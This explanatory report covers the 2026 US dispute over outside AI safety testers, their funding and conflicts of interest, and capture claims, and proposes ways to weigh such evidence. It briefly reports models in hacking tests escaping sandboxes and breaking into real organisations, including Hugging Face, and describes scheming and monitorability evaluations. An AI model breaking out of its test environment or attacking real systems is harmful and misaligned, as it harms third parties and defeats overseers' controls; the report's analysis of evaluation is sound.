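# Who tests AI models for safety, who pays, and who gains from AI alarm

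## What is being claimed about AI safety testing and AI alarm?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They bring in outsiders for part of that work, but few outside organisations do it. In the second half of 2026, those organisations and the donors who fund some of them became the subject of a political dispute in the United States. Critics alleged that the testers were not independent, that the same pool of money paid for both the testers and public warnings about AI, and that the warnings served someone's business or political interests.

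### Who is involved

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all develop *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such companies are usually called *labs*. A *third-party evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or reviews its safety practices. The two that matter most to this dispute are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Irregular. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews the labs' own risk reports. Irregular is a Tel Aviv startup with roughly 45 employees that tests how well models can hack. Governments also test models, through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States.

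Much of the money for AI safety nonprofits comes from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, though the two bodies are legally separate. Campaigners on AI include super PACs, which are US political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, favours light regulation of AI. In the autumn, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed out of a promised second donation to it of $25 million, according to Shapira in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*.

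### What a pre-release test is

A New York Times report republished by The Indian Express described how Irregular usually tests a model. Its staff put the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that often has no internet connection, and instruct it to carry out a cyberattack. They tell the model that the environment is safe and that it should do whatever the goal requires. Sometimes the task is impossible, and the testers score the techniques the model tries. In other tests, they score how effectively it hacks a target. After days or weeks of work, they judge how good a hacker the model would be and recommend safeguards. The lab typically reports the results in a *system card*, the document it publishes alongside the model.

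A lab could do all of this itself, and does much of it. It brings in outside evaluators partly for their skill and partly because the public has little reason to trust a company that grades its own work. Another reason is secrecy. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. So it shows the material to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Anthropic adds that an evaluator should hold no equity in the lab and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This standard is sensible, but the lab still decides who the evaluators are and what they see, and much of the 2026 dispute stems from that.

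### Conflict of interest, regulatory capture, effective altruism

Most of the allegations are of conflicts of interest. The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave an influential account of the concept in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. A professional's primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, such as the patient's health for a doctor or valid results for a researcher. Secondary interests include income, reputation, friends and family. A *conflict of interest* is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence the professional's judgement about the primary one. Thompson considered most secondary interests respectable and objected only to the weight they might carry in the decision. Outsiders cannot see that weight, so rules about conflicts are based on circumstances rather than motives.

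A conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone acts on it. An auditor who is married to the finance director of the company she audits has a conflict from her first day, though her audit may still be accurate. Saying that an evaluator has a conflict of interest is therefore different from saying that it slanted its findings, which needs separate evidence. For an AI evaluator, the primary interest is an accurate account of the model. Secondary interests might be fees, the hope of another invitation, friendships inside the lab, or attachment to a cause.

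Critics of the evaluators also have secondary interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar until May 2026 and still advises President Trump. He has invested in Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, develops AI models. Shyam Sankar, another prominent critic, is chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software. These interests don't make either man wrong, and the same applies to METR's grant funding.

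*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A lab's support for a law doesn't prove capture, because the law might serve the public and cost the lab money. Slow regulation is also different from captured regulation, although Sacks tends to conflate them. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan and admiring account, quotes him in August 2026 on a proposed oversight body that he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that it would delay every model and become "pure regulatory capture". The delay would also hurt Anthropic, so to support the charge of capture, someone would have to show that it hurt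 Anthropic's rivals more.

*Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement for doing the most good with the resources available. It grew out of the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if we should ruin our clothes to save a drowning child, we should also make larger sacrifices for people in distant countries. *Effective Altruism*, an explainer in The Standard from the news agency AFP, describes what followed. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to found GiveWell, which compares charities by their results. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The movement's main causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

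Effective altruists (EAs) class AI as a catastrophic risk, a concern that matters most to the movement's longtermists, who give great weight to future generations. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) writes that EA-linked groups have funded AI safety for years, and that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. The movement's opponents usually mention its famous donor Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who was sentenced to 25 years for fraud in 2024.

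### Four claims

People in the dispute tend to make several charges in one breath. They come apart into four:

1. Too few organisations do the testing.
2. Testers lean towards whoever pays them or lets them in.
3. Labs profit from alarm about their own products.
4. Safety claims are an organised campaign for political power.

Claim 1 gained force from a series of accidents in Irregular's tests, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got internet access by mistake and broke into the systems of real organisations. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), a partisan piece, states the claim most sharply and blames Irregular for the hacking at all three labs. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, says that one underlying misconfiguration caused the trouble and that the firm has since fixed it. His answer defends Irregular's competence but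 hardly counts against claim 1, because a critic of concentration would expect one mistake to reach several labs. Even honest testers can pass the same error to every lab if there are only a few of them. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, holds that the labs need firms like Irregular and that the testers need better safeguards.

The more elaborate of the two versions of claim 2 comes from the Substack author Kevin Bass. In what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, posted on X, Bass (2026) alleged that METR depends on the value of Anthropic shares held by a foundation behind its funding, and wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." METR says in its conflict policy that it has never taken payment for an assessment that names a company. If that is true, the payroll claim is false as written, and the remaining allegation is that METR depends on Anthropic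 indirectly, through donors. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the allegations without checking them and included two replies. Moskovitz said that all his Anthropic shares are in a foundation and do not benefit him personally. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that the shares did not go to his organisation.

The plain version of the criticism does not involve donors. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR had itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A METR publication also supports the point about authority. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk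 Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but that it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions during that process.

Sacks is the best-known proponent of claim 3. On a podcast in May 2025, he called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but said that Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence and had an agenda. By October 2025, he was calling that agenda a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Alarm might benefit a rich company by leading frightened legislators to write rules that it can afford to follow but startups can't. Bass adds that fear might also work as advertising, because a model that seems dangerous also seems powerful and therefore worth buying. The two mechanisms need separate evidence. Amodei rejects the premise.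 He told CBS News, for *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that "there are real dangers", and accused his own industry of having lied about the risks.

Claim 4 comes mostly from the Trump administration and its allies. Sacks speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations that push for tougher regulation. In Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), Sankar calls the movement a "doomsday cult" that dominates the labs. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, obtained a memo whose author wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and placed Amodei among its builders. (Curi and Caputo say that the author was a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House, though the memo circulated there and some later coverage calls it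 a White House memo.) A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also told Curi and Caputo that what the movement says about AI safety is "bullshit".

Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, both deny belonging to the effective altruism movement. The memo's author still treats family as evidence, because Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, the GiveWell founder, who also co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic. The movement's leaders dispute that it is a disciplined campaign. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI. Others there stressed that it has no leader or spokesperson. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo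 eficaz*, says he at first took the Defense Department's slogan against the movement for satire.

### Where the claims pull against each other

These charges do not form one consistent accusation, and METR is the clearest example. Its critics accuse it of being too kind to Anthropic and also of belonging to a network that spreads alarm about AI. Bass's answer is that "They are selling the problem, and then selling the solution to the problem". METR could raise alarm about AI in general while reassuring people about Anthropic, and one could look for that pattern by comparing its reports on different labs. But Bass also counts Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as a product of the loop. Coxon said in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", which does not fit the pattern because it raises alarm about Anthropic itself.

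Claims 2 and 3 have a similar problem. If danger sells, a tester who wants to please a lab should exaggerate the danger, but the usual complaint about friendly testers is that they play it down. Both could be true if the lab wants to hear that its model is powerful and its safeguards work. A critic then has to say which of those findings is biased and in which direction, because calling a tester biased doesn't by itself predict what it will report.

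Sankar and Sacks are allies, but they describe the people in AI labs differently. Sankar says the labs are full of sincere believers in a prophecy, while Sacks says Anthropic is running a calculated strategy. A company might contain both kinds of people, but evidence of sincere belief counts against the charge of calculation. Effort describes Irregular as part of a campaign of apocalyptic messaging, but the firm's head told The New York Times, "I don't think that we have to be afraid".

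### July to December 2026

The dates for Irregular's incidents are those in Effort's list of disclosures.

- July: OpenAI reveals that agents it was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI technology.
- July: OpenAI and Anthropic endorse a letter in which more than 1,000 employees of AI companies ask the US government to help slow development.
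- 30 July: Anthropic discloses three incidents from tests that Irregular ran.
- 4–6 August: OpenAI, then Meta, report incidents of their own in Irregular's tests.
- 14 August: Irregular publishes its account of the error and the repairs.
- 8 September: Coxon issues his public warning.
- 9 September: Anthropic raises its count of incidents to four.
- 12 September: Amodei calls for a slower pace and asks every lab to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with access comparable to an employee's.
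- 14 September: Bass and Effort publish their allegations, and Trump calls the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".
- 24 September: Curi and Caputo report the memo against effective altruism.
- 29 September: Anthropic and other companies sign a White House accord and promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.
- 30 September: a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirms an investigation of the labs that also takes in METR, as Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, report.
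- 15 October: Anthropic announces that it has begun giving a METR team employee-like access.
- 26 October: the FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company files to go public; Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) notes that the agency has announced no legal action.
- 19 November: Anthropic's shares start trading, according to the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, who also mentions that OpenAI now has "somewhat embedded evaluators".
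- Early December: Amodei publishes a second essay on pacing, with a five-part proposal for legislation, which Zvi, in *AI #197*, records.

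## What evidence would show that an interest has shaped a safety claim?

Almost everyone in the 2026 dispute has something to gain from it, including the labs, the testers, the donors and the critics. Finding an interest is therefore easy, but it is weaker evidence that the interest shaped a claim than people on either side tend to assume.

A *circumstantial ad hominem* is an attempt to discredit a claim by citing the speaker's reasons for wanting people to believe it. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* lists it as a fallacy because a biased person can still be right. Anthropic's models might be dangerous even if the company earns more from a frightened public, and AI regulation might be a bad idea even if Sacks's investments would do better without it.

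People may commit this fallacy less often than textbooks suggest. In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, Hitchcock describes a 2005 talk by Howard Barker, a cloud physicist at Canada's weather service. One of Barker's slides said that almost all criticism of climate predictions was backed by people with much to lose from a change in policy. When someone asked what the audience should conclude, Barker answered that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested to him that the slide was a warning to examine the critics' arguments very carefully, and Barker replied, "Exactly!" Hitchcock considers such a warning perfectly legitimate. His reading of the slide is generous, since Barker's first answer went well beyond a warning, but he is right that the warning itself is legitimate. Bass's charge that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" would, if true,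 be a good reason to check METR's reports, but not to believe the opposite of what they say.

### How far to discount an interested speaker

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other on a subject the layperson can't judge. One of his clues is whether the experts have interests at stake. If exactly one of them has a reason to lie, the other deserves more trust, all else being equal. Interests can also bias an honest expert. A witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly has a reputation to protect, and may sincerely arrive at opinions that suit it. The clue helps much less when both experts have interests, which is roughly the case when someone weighs a lab's warning against an investor's denial.

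How much to discount a statement depends on a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Multiplying the reader's initial odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A tester who would call a model safe whatever the tests found has a ratio of 1, so their claim doesn't move the odds in either direction, and the reader needs a source that doesn't depend on that tester. An interest therefore justifies giving testimony less weight and asking for more independent checks.

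Goldman applies the same arithmetic to agreement between experts. Suppose that X asserts a hypothesis H and that Y then asserts it too. Writing X and Y for their assertions, the ratio for the pair is:

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)

If Y is just as likely to follow X when H is false as when H is true, the second fraction equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with followers who accept whatever the guru says, but the result would be the same if Y agreed with X only 40% of the time, whether H is true or false. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y has some chance of catching X's mistake, perhaps by running a separate experiment or critically examining X's reasons.

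On both sides of the AI dispute, agreement is weaker evidence when the sources aren't independent. Warnings from ten safety nonprofits that share a funder and a reading list may count as fewer than ten, and ten websites that repeat Bass's allegations without checking them count as about one source. Goldman also worries that whole research communities may overstate their evidence to win funding, since an outsider who asks around will find only people who agree. He thinks track records may be a layperson's best guide. For example, only an expert can predict an eclipse, but anyone can check whether it happens on the predicted day. People can check a lab's forecast of what its next model will do in the same way within months, but they can't check a forecast of catastrophe, or at least not in time for the result to be useful.

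### Cheap warnings and costly acts

When a lab warns that its own products are dangerous, critics suspect it is promoting them, while supporters think it is being candid. As the ratio shows, the warning alone is weak evidence for either view. Here, a company is *sincere* if it believes in the danger, and *cynical* if it doesn't but warns because it benefits from doing so. All the percentages in this table are invented for illustration.

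| What the company does | Sincere companies that do this | Cynical companies that do this | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a public warning | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% | 22% |
| Holds back a finished model for three months | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% | 71% |
| Never holds a model back | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% | 15% |

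On these numbers, the warning should barely change anyone's mind, because a cynical company would issue it almost as readily as a sincere one. The delay is stronger evidence of sincerity. Most sincere companies don't delay, but cynical ones hardly ever do, so even someone who started out doubtful should think a company that delays is probably sincere. As the last row shows, the absence of a delay is only weak evidence of cynicism, because most companies of both kinds never delay.

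Economists call an act like the delay a *costly signal*. Suppose the act costs the company *c* in lost profit and gains it *b* in reputation, sales or favourable rules. A cynical company acts only if *b* is greater than *c*. A sincere company also counts the harm it expects to prevent, *h*, and acts if *b* + *h* is greater than *c*. The act therefore distinguishes a sincere company from a cynical one only when *c* is between *b* and *b* + *h*, because both would act if *c* were lower and neither would if it were higher.

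Arguments about whether a lab's sacrifice was real are mostly about *b*. A lab that delays a model may have lacked the chips to run it anyway. A lab that supports an expensive law may expect its rivals to suffer more, a possibility that economic theories of regulation emphasise. In both cases the net cost could be zero despite the large visible cost.

A sacrifice is also evidence only about what someone believes, and people often make large sacrifices for false beliefs. A lab, for example, could hold back a harmless model out of honest fear. The same test applies to those who dismiss the danger. If an investor calls AI risk overblown, and his shares would rise if the public agreed, his statement is weak evidence of what he believes. He would be more persuasive if he argued for a policy that lost him money.

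### Carpenter and Moss's test for capture

Regulatory capture is a charge about what happened to a law or its enforcement, so an interest alone can't establish it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out what anyone who alleges capture ought to supply:

1. A *defeasible* account of the public interest, meaning one that other people could show to be mistaken.
2. A shift in policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's.
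3. Action and intent by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss, both of Harvard, call the full set of evidence the "gold standard". Someone who has only part of it should be careful about what they claim to have shown.

Allegations usually have the least evidence for what an industry did and what it intended. An industry can benefit from a rule by coincidence, through a regulator's mistake, or because the rule serves both the public and the industry. Showing a motive isn't enough, since an industry nearly always has one. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a son quarrel bitterly with his father a few days before the father's death. The quarrel is a reason to investigate the son, but it isn't enough to convict him.

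Carpenter and Moss believe that people allege capture far more often than they show it, and trace the habit partly to scholars. George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 theory held that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, advised researchers to deduce a law's purpose from its effects. Another economist, Roger Noll, objected that every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so a search for winners is virtually certain to find some. In *Fatal Tradeoffs* (1992), W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on cotton dust in factories once they had complied. He presumed that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the difficulty of changing any American policy, broad public support, or inertia would explain the silence equally well. Critics make Viscusi's inference today when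 an AI lab endorses a law that requires what the lab already does.

Vivid documents cause the same trouble. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision that was "almost entirely nominal", and would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter shows that one interested man predicted the railroads would capture the commission, not that they did, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Similarly, a leaked email in which a lab executive hoped that a safety law would crush startups would be damning about the executive, but it wouldn't show what the law did.

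Some famous claims of regulatory capture have not held up under closer study. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and scholars long attributed this to quiet pressure from existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that when Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record, the evidence for capture was "essentially zero". Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and radio makers. Even a solid correlation between what an industry wants and what an agency does can have explanations other than capture. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, mentions ordinary political representation and the possibility that the public and the industry wanted the same thing.

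Recent writing on AI has some of the same weaknesses. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI laws are prone to capture because the industry is rich, concentrated and better informed than its regulators. This is a reason to watch for capture in future laws, but it doesn't show that any existing law has been captured. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) is more specific. It examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, records each witness's affiliation, and looks for the ideas about AI that dominated the discussion. Work like this can show who had the senators' attention and whose framing prevailed, but other evidence would be needed to show that a law then moved away from the public interest.

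It's fair to object that companies rarely write down an intention to bend the law, and that a company that lobbied skilfully enough might leave no trace and pass the test. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases, and prefer that error because they consider false alarms much more common. Their standard seems right for anyone who states as fact that a company captured a law, but it's too high for someone designing safeguards, who can bar regulators from owning shares in the companies they regulate without first proving that shares have corrupted anybody.

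The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld, then looking for policy that serves the industry at the expense of what the statute intended. This works for an agency that neglects its duties, but it helps much less when people suspect the statute itself, as they do with the AI safety bills that labs support.

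Carpenter and Moss say that capture can also weaken regulation. They call this *corrosive capture* and believe it is now probably the more common form. The same test therefore applies to companies that defeat or weaken an AI safety law as to companies that sponsor one. They also allow that groups outside the industry, such as labour unions and activists, can capture regulation, so the test can cover effective altruist donors too.

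Finally, they treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a rule has benefits *B* and costs *K*, and capture reduces its value by *C*. If no minimum return is required, the capture is *strong* when *C* is greater than *B* − *K*, because the public would be better off without the rule. If *C* is smaller, the capture is *weak* and the rule is still worth having. Sacks skips this step when he uses the phrase "pure regulatory capture". Even if Anthropic had bent the proposed oversight body to its advantage, someone would still have to show that the damage outweighed the good.

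### Five rungs

Most of the charges against evaluators concern a finding rather than a law, but the same gap between motive and effect opens up. The evidence can reach any of five rungs:

1. A tie exists between the person making the safety claim and someone with a stake in it.
2. The tie is material, meaning that losing it would hurt.
3. The tie gave someone an opportunity to influence the work.
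4. The output differs from what an untied party would have produced.
5. The tie caused the difference.

Critics in this dispute often use diagrams of funding networks. A diagram might show a foundation that holds shares in a lab and funds a grantmaker, which in turn funds a nonprofit that reviews the lab. Each line represents a tie, and if the author adds the sums of money and their share of each budget, the diagram can also show that a tie is material. It can't show that the tie influenced the work, because it contains nothing about how anyone did the work or what they found. AI safety is also such a small field that two or three steps will connect almost any two people. An honest field would therefore produce nearly the same diagram as a corrupt one, so as evidence of corruption the diagram has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

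The evidence about METR's relations with Anthropic is uneven. METR disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, so a social tie exists. The financial tie is disputed even at the lowest rung, since Berger denies that the Anthropic shares went to Coefficient Giving at all. There is good evidence that Anthropic had an opportunity to influence METR's work. In their published review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and her colleagues wrote that the company could veto or redact the review. They also wrote that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions in the process, which is evidence against influence by that route, though it comes from one of the two parties. To reach the fourth rung, a critic would need a reviewer with no ties to Anthropic who read the same material and came to a harsher view.

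Even when studies with different sponsors reach different conclusions, it is hard to show that sponsorship caused the difference. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. That large difference is a good reason to be wary of company-sponsored analyses as a group. But the companies may have paid mainly for analyses of drugs they expected to look good, in which case honest analysts would also have written more favourable reports for them. The surest way to tell whether sponsorship influenced the conclusions is to assign the payer at random, as experimenters have done with auditors.

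A financial tie can also affect which safety claims the public hears without changing anybody's judgement. A lab that can pick its testers may pick those who already think its models are safe. Donors who worry about AI tend to fund researchers who already worry, and an opponent of regulation will find commentators who never wanted any. A search of these people's emails and bank records would not show that money had changed their views. Evidence of selection would have to come from the people who were passed over, such as testers whom a lab declined to invite back after a harsh report.

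### The records that would settle each claim

| Claim | Records that would settle it | What the public can see | What mostly stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few organisations do the testing | For each model, who tested it, for what, for how long and with what access | System cards that name testers; accounts of the 2026 incidents by the labs and Irregular | Contracts; tests that no system card mentions; how much work each tester could take on |
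| Testers lean towards whoever pays them or lets them in | Contracts; fees as a share of income; drafts; unpublished findings; repeat tests by untied parties | METR's conflict policy; the terms of some reviews; US nonprofits' tax filings | Fees paid to private firms; drafts; findings that nobody published |
| Labs profit from alarm about their own products | Sales before and after warnings, at labs that warned and labs that didn't; the cost of each law to each company; internal messages about why a lab warned | Warnings and their dates; the accounts of listed companies; the texts of bills | Sales to individual customers; marketing plans; internal messages |
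| Safety claims are an organised campaign for political power | Donor lists; grant agreements; lobbying and election spending; messages between donors and the groups they fund | Super PACs' donors; federal lobbying reports; private foundations' grants and investments | Donors to nonprofits that don't have to name them; conditions on grants; messages |

The claim about concentration is the easiest to settle because doing so mostly requires counting and doesn't involve judging anyone's motives. People could still disagree about how many testers would be enough.

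Repeat tests would reveal more about bias than all the financial records together. If an independent organisation tested the same model with the same access and kept getting the same results, it would hardly matter who had paid the original tester. If its results were consistently worse for the lab, the contracts and drafts could help to explain why. Where a lab can veto a review, the public sees only the reviews the lab allowed, so a run of favourable ones could mean either that the lab is careful or that it blocked the unfavourable ones. Comparing the number of reviews evaluators started with the number they published would help to show which.

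The third claim says both that labs profit from alarm and that they raise it in order to profit. Sales figures could confirm the first part without any evidence about motive, since labs might profit without intending to. Confirming the second part requires internal messages or a revealing pattern of behaviour, such as warnings that stop when they start to hurt sales. Anthropic's stock market listing in November helps with the sales figures, because US law requires listed companies to publish quarterly accounts. But those accounts won't separate customers who came because of a warning from customers who came because the model was better.

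One accusation is that safety is a pretext for a political campaign to gain power. Evidence of donors and coordination is easy to find, but it doesn't show that the campaign is insincere. Most political causes have both, including the cause of light regulation. Grant agreements that dictated conclusions would support the accusation, as would donors who dropped groups for publishing inconvenient results. The accusation would look much weaker if donors kept funding researchers who told them that the danger was smaller than they thought.

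Companies with nothing to hide also keep their contracts and messages confidential, so an ordinary refusal to publish them is almost no evidence that a company is hiding something. A refusal is stronger evidence when the company has promised openness, or when it releases the flattering documents and withholds the rest. The FTC can compel the labs to hand over records that journalists can't get, though the public would ordinarily see them only if the agency brought a case.

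## Who tests frontier AI models, who pays, and how concentrated is the work?

Labs keep their contracts with testers private, but most of the testers' names are public. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, surveyed the labs. OpenAI said in its response, published in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it had worked with the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research, and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular). These testers include businesses, a nonprofit funded by donations, and public bodies.

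### Companies that test for labs

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired it to find out how people might misuse their models for cyberattacks or fraud, and it has also tested models for Meta. In September 2025 it announced raising $80 million, mainly from venture capitalists. Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures led the round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025). The Israeli business paper Globes, citing CNBC, reports that the company was valued at $450 million at the time. Its staff was small for a company that tests models from four of the biggest labs. Globes, citing the data company PitchBook, puts it at about 35, while The New York Times reported roughly 45 in the same month.

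The $80 million gives Irregular some protection against an unhappy client. At a generous $500,000 per employee per year, the money would have paid for 45 people for about three and a half years. But investors who value such a small company at $450 million presumably expect it to grow, and only a handful of labs need pre-release tests. Irregular also offers defensive tools, and it wrote a paper with Anthropic on keeping models and user data secure. A lab that fell out with Irregular could therefore withdraw other work as well as testing.

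Apollo Research is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. It specialises in *scheming*, when a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It also offers a product for monitoring AI systems. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as credits for using its models. No payment depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. OpenAI doesn't name them, so we can't tell from this policy whether Apollo accepts.

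In November 2026 OpenAI also brought in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible takeover at that price creates a much bigger conflict of interest than a testing fee. Turning down that much money also suggests independence, unless Goodfire's owners were hoping for a better price.

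### Nonprofits that take access but not fees

Nonprofit testers can refuse a lab's money, but they still need access to its models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes METR as saying it had received non-public access and computing credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies without any formal arrangement. METR has since gained much deeper access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating labs let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the reasoning those models write out before answering. METR wrote a private report for each lab and then a public one, and the labs approved which non-public information the public report could contain. METR's work is funded by donors, who are covered in a later section.

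The nonprofit Transluce gives an unusually full account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December 2026, its staff have six weeks to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. OpenAI also vets each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access.

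Transluce controls what its report says, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. However, Transluce will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under these terms, OpenAI couldn't punish a harsh report by withholding a fee, but it could still decline to invite Transluce back.

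### Counting the testers

Economists often measure concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of each supplier's share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The value is 1 for a single supplier, 0.5 for two equal suppliers, and 0.1 for ten equal suppliers. Squaring the shares makes large suppliers count for more. Some authorities express the shares as percentages, so the maximum is 10,000.

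The table below applies the index to one recent model each from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra), Anthropic (Claude Mythos 5.2) and Meta (Muse Spark). It leaves out Google. Each mention is one outside tester examining one model for one kind of risk.

The mentions come from system cards and reports about the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on UK AISI's and Apollo's tests of alignment, which is whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It also has a section on UK AISI's test of monitorability, which is how easily a monitor can spot bad behaviour. Irregular describes its hacking tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and SecureBio refers to its assessment of the same model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names UK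 AISI, Frontier Design and METR. Zvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's test was about the automation of AI research. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* includes Muse Spark in its list of system-card tests.

| Risk area | Testers and mentions | Total mentions | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Irregular 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Biology | SecureBio 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Automated AI research | METR 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
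| Alignment and monitorability | Apollo Research 2, UK AISI 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Area not specified | UK AISI 1, Frontier Design 1 | 2 | not calculated |
| All areas together | UK AISI 3, Apollo Research 2, four others 1 each | 9 | 0.21 |

The overall figure is equivalent to about 2,100 on the 10,000-point scale, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Even this understates the concentration, because the testers can't easily replace each other. SecureBio's skill in biology doesn't help if Irregular gets a hacking test wrong. The figures for separate risk areas therefore matter more, and three of them are at the maximum.

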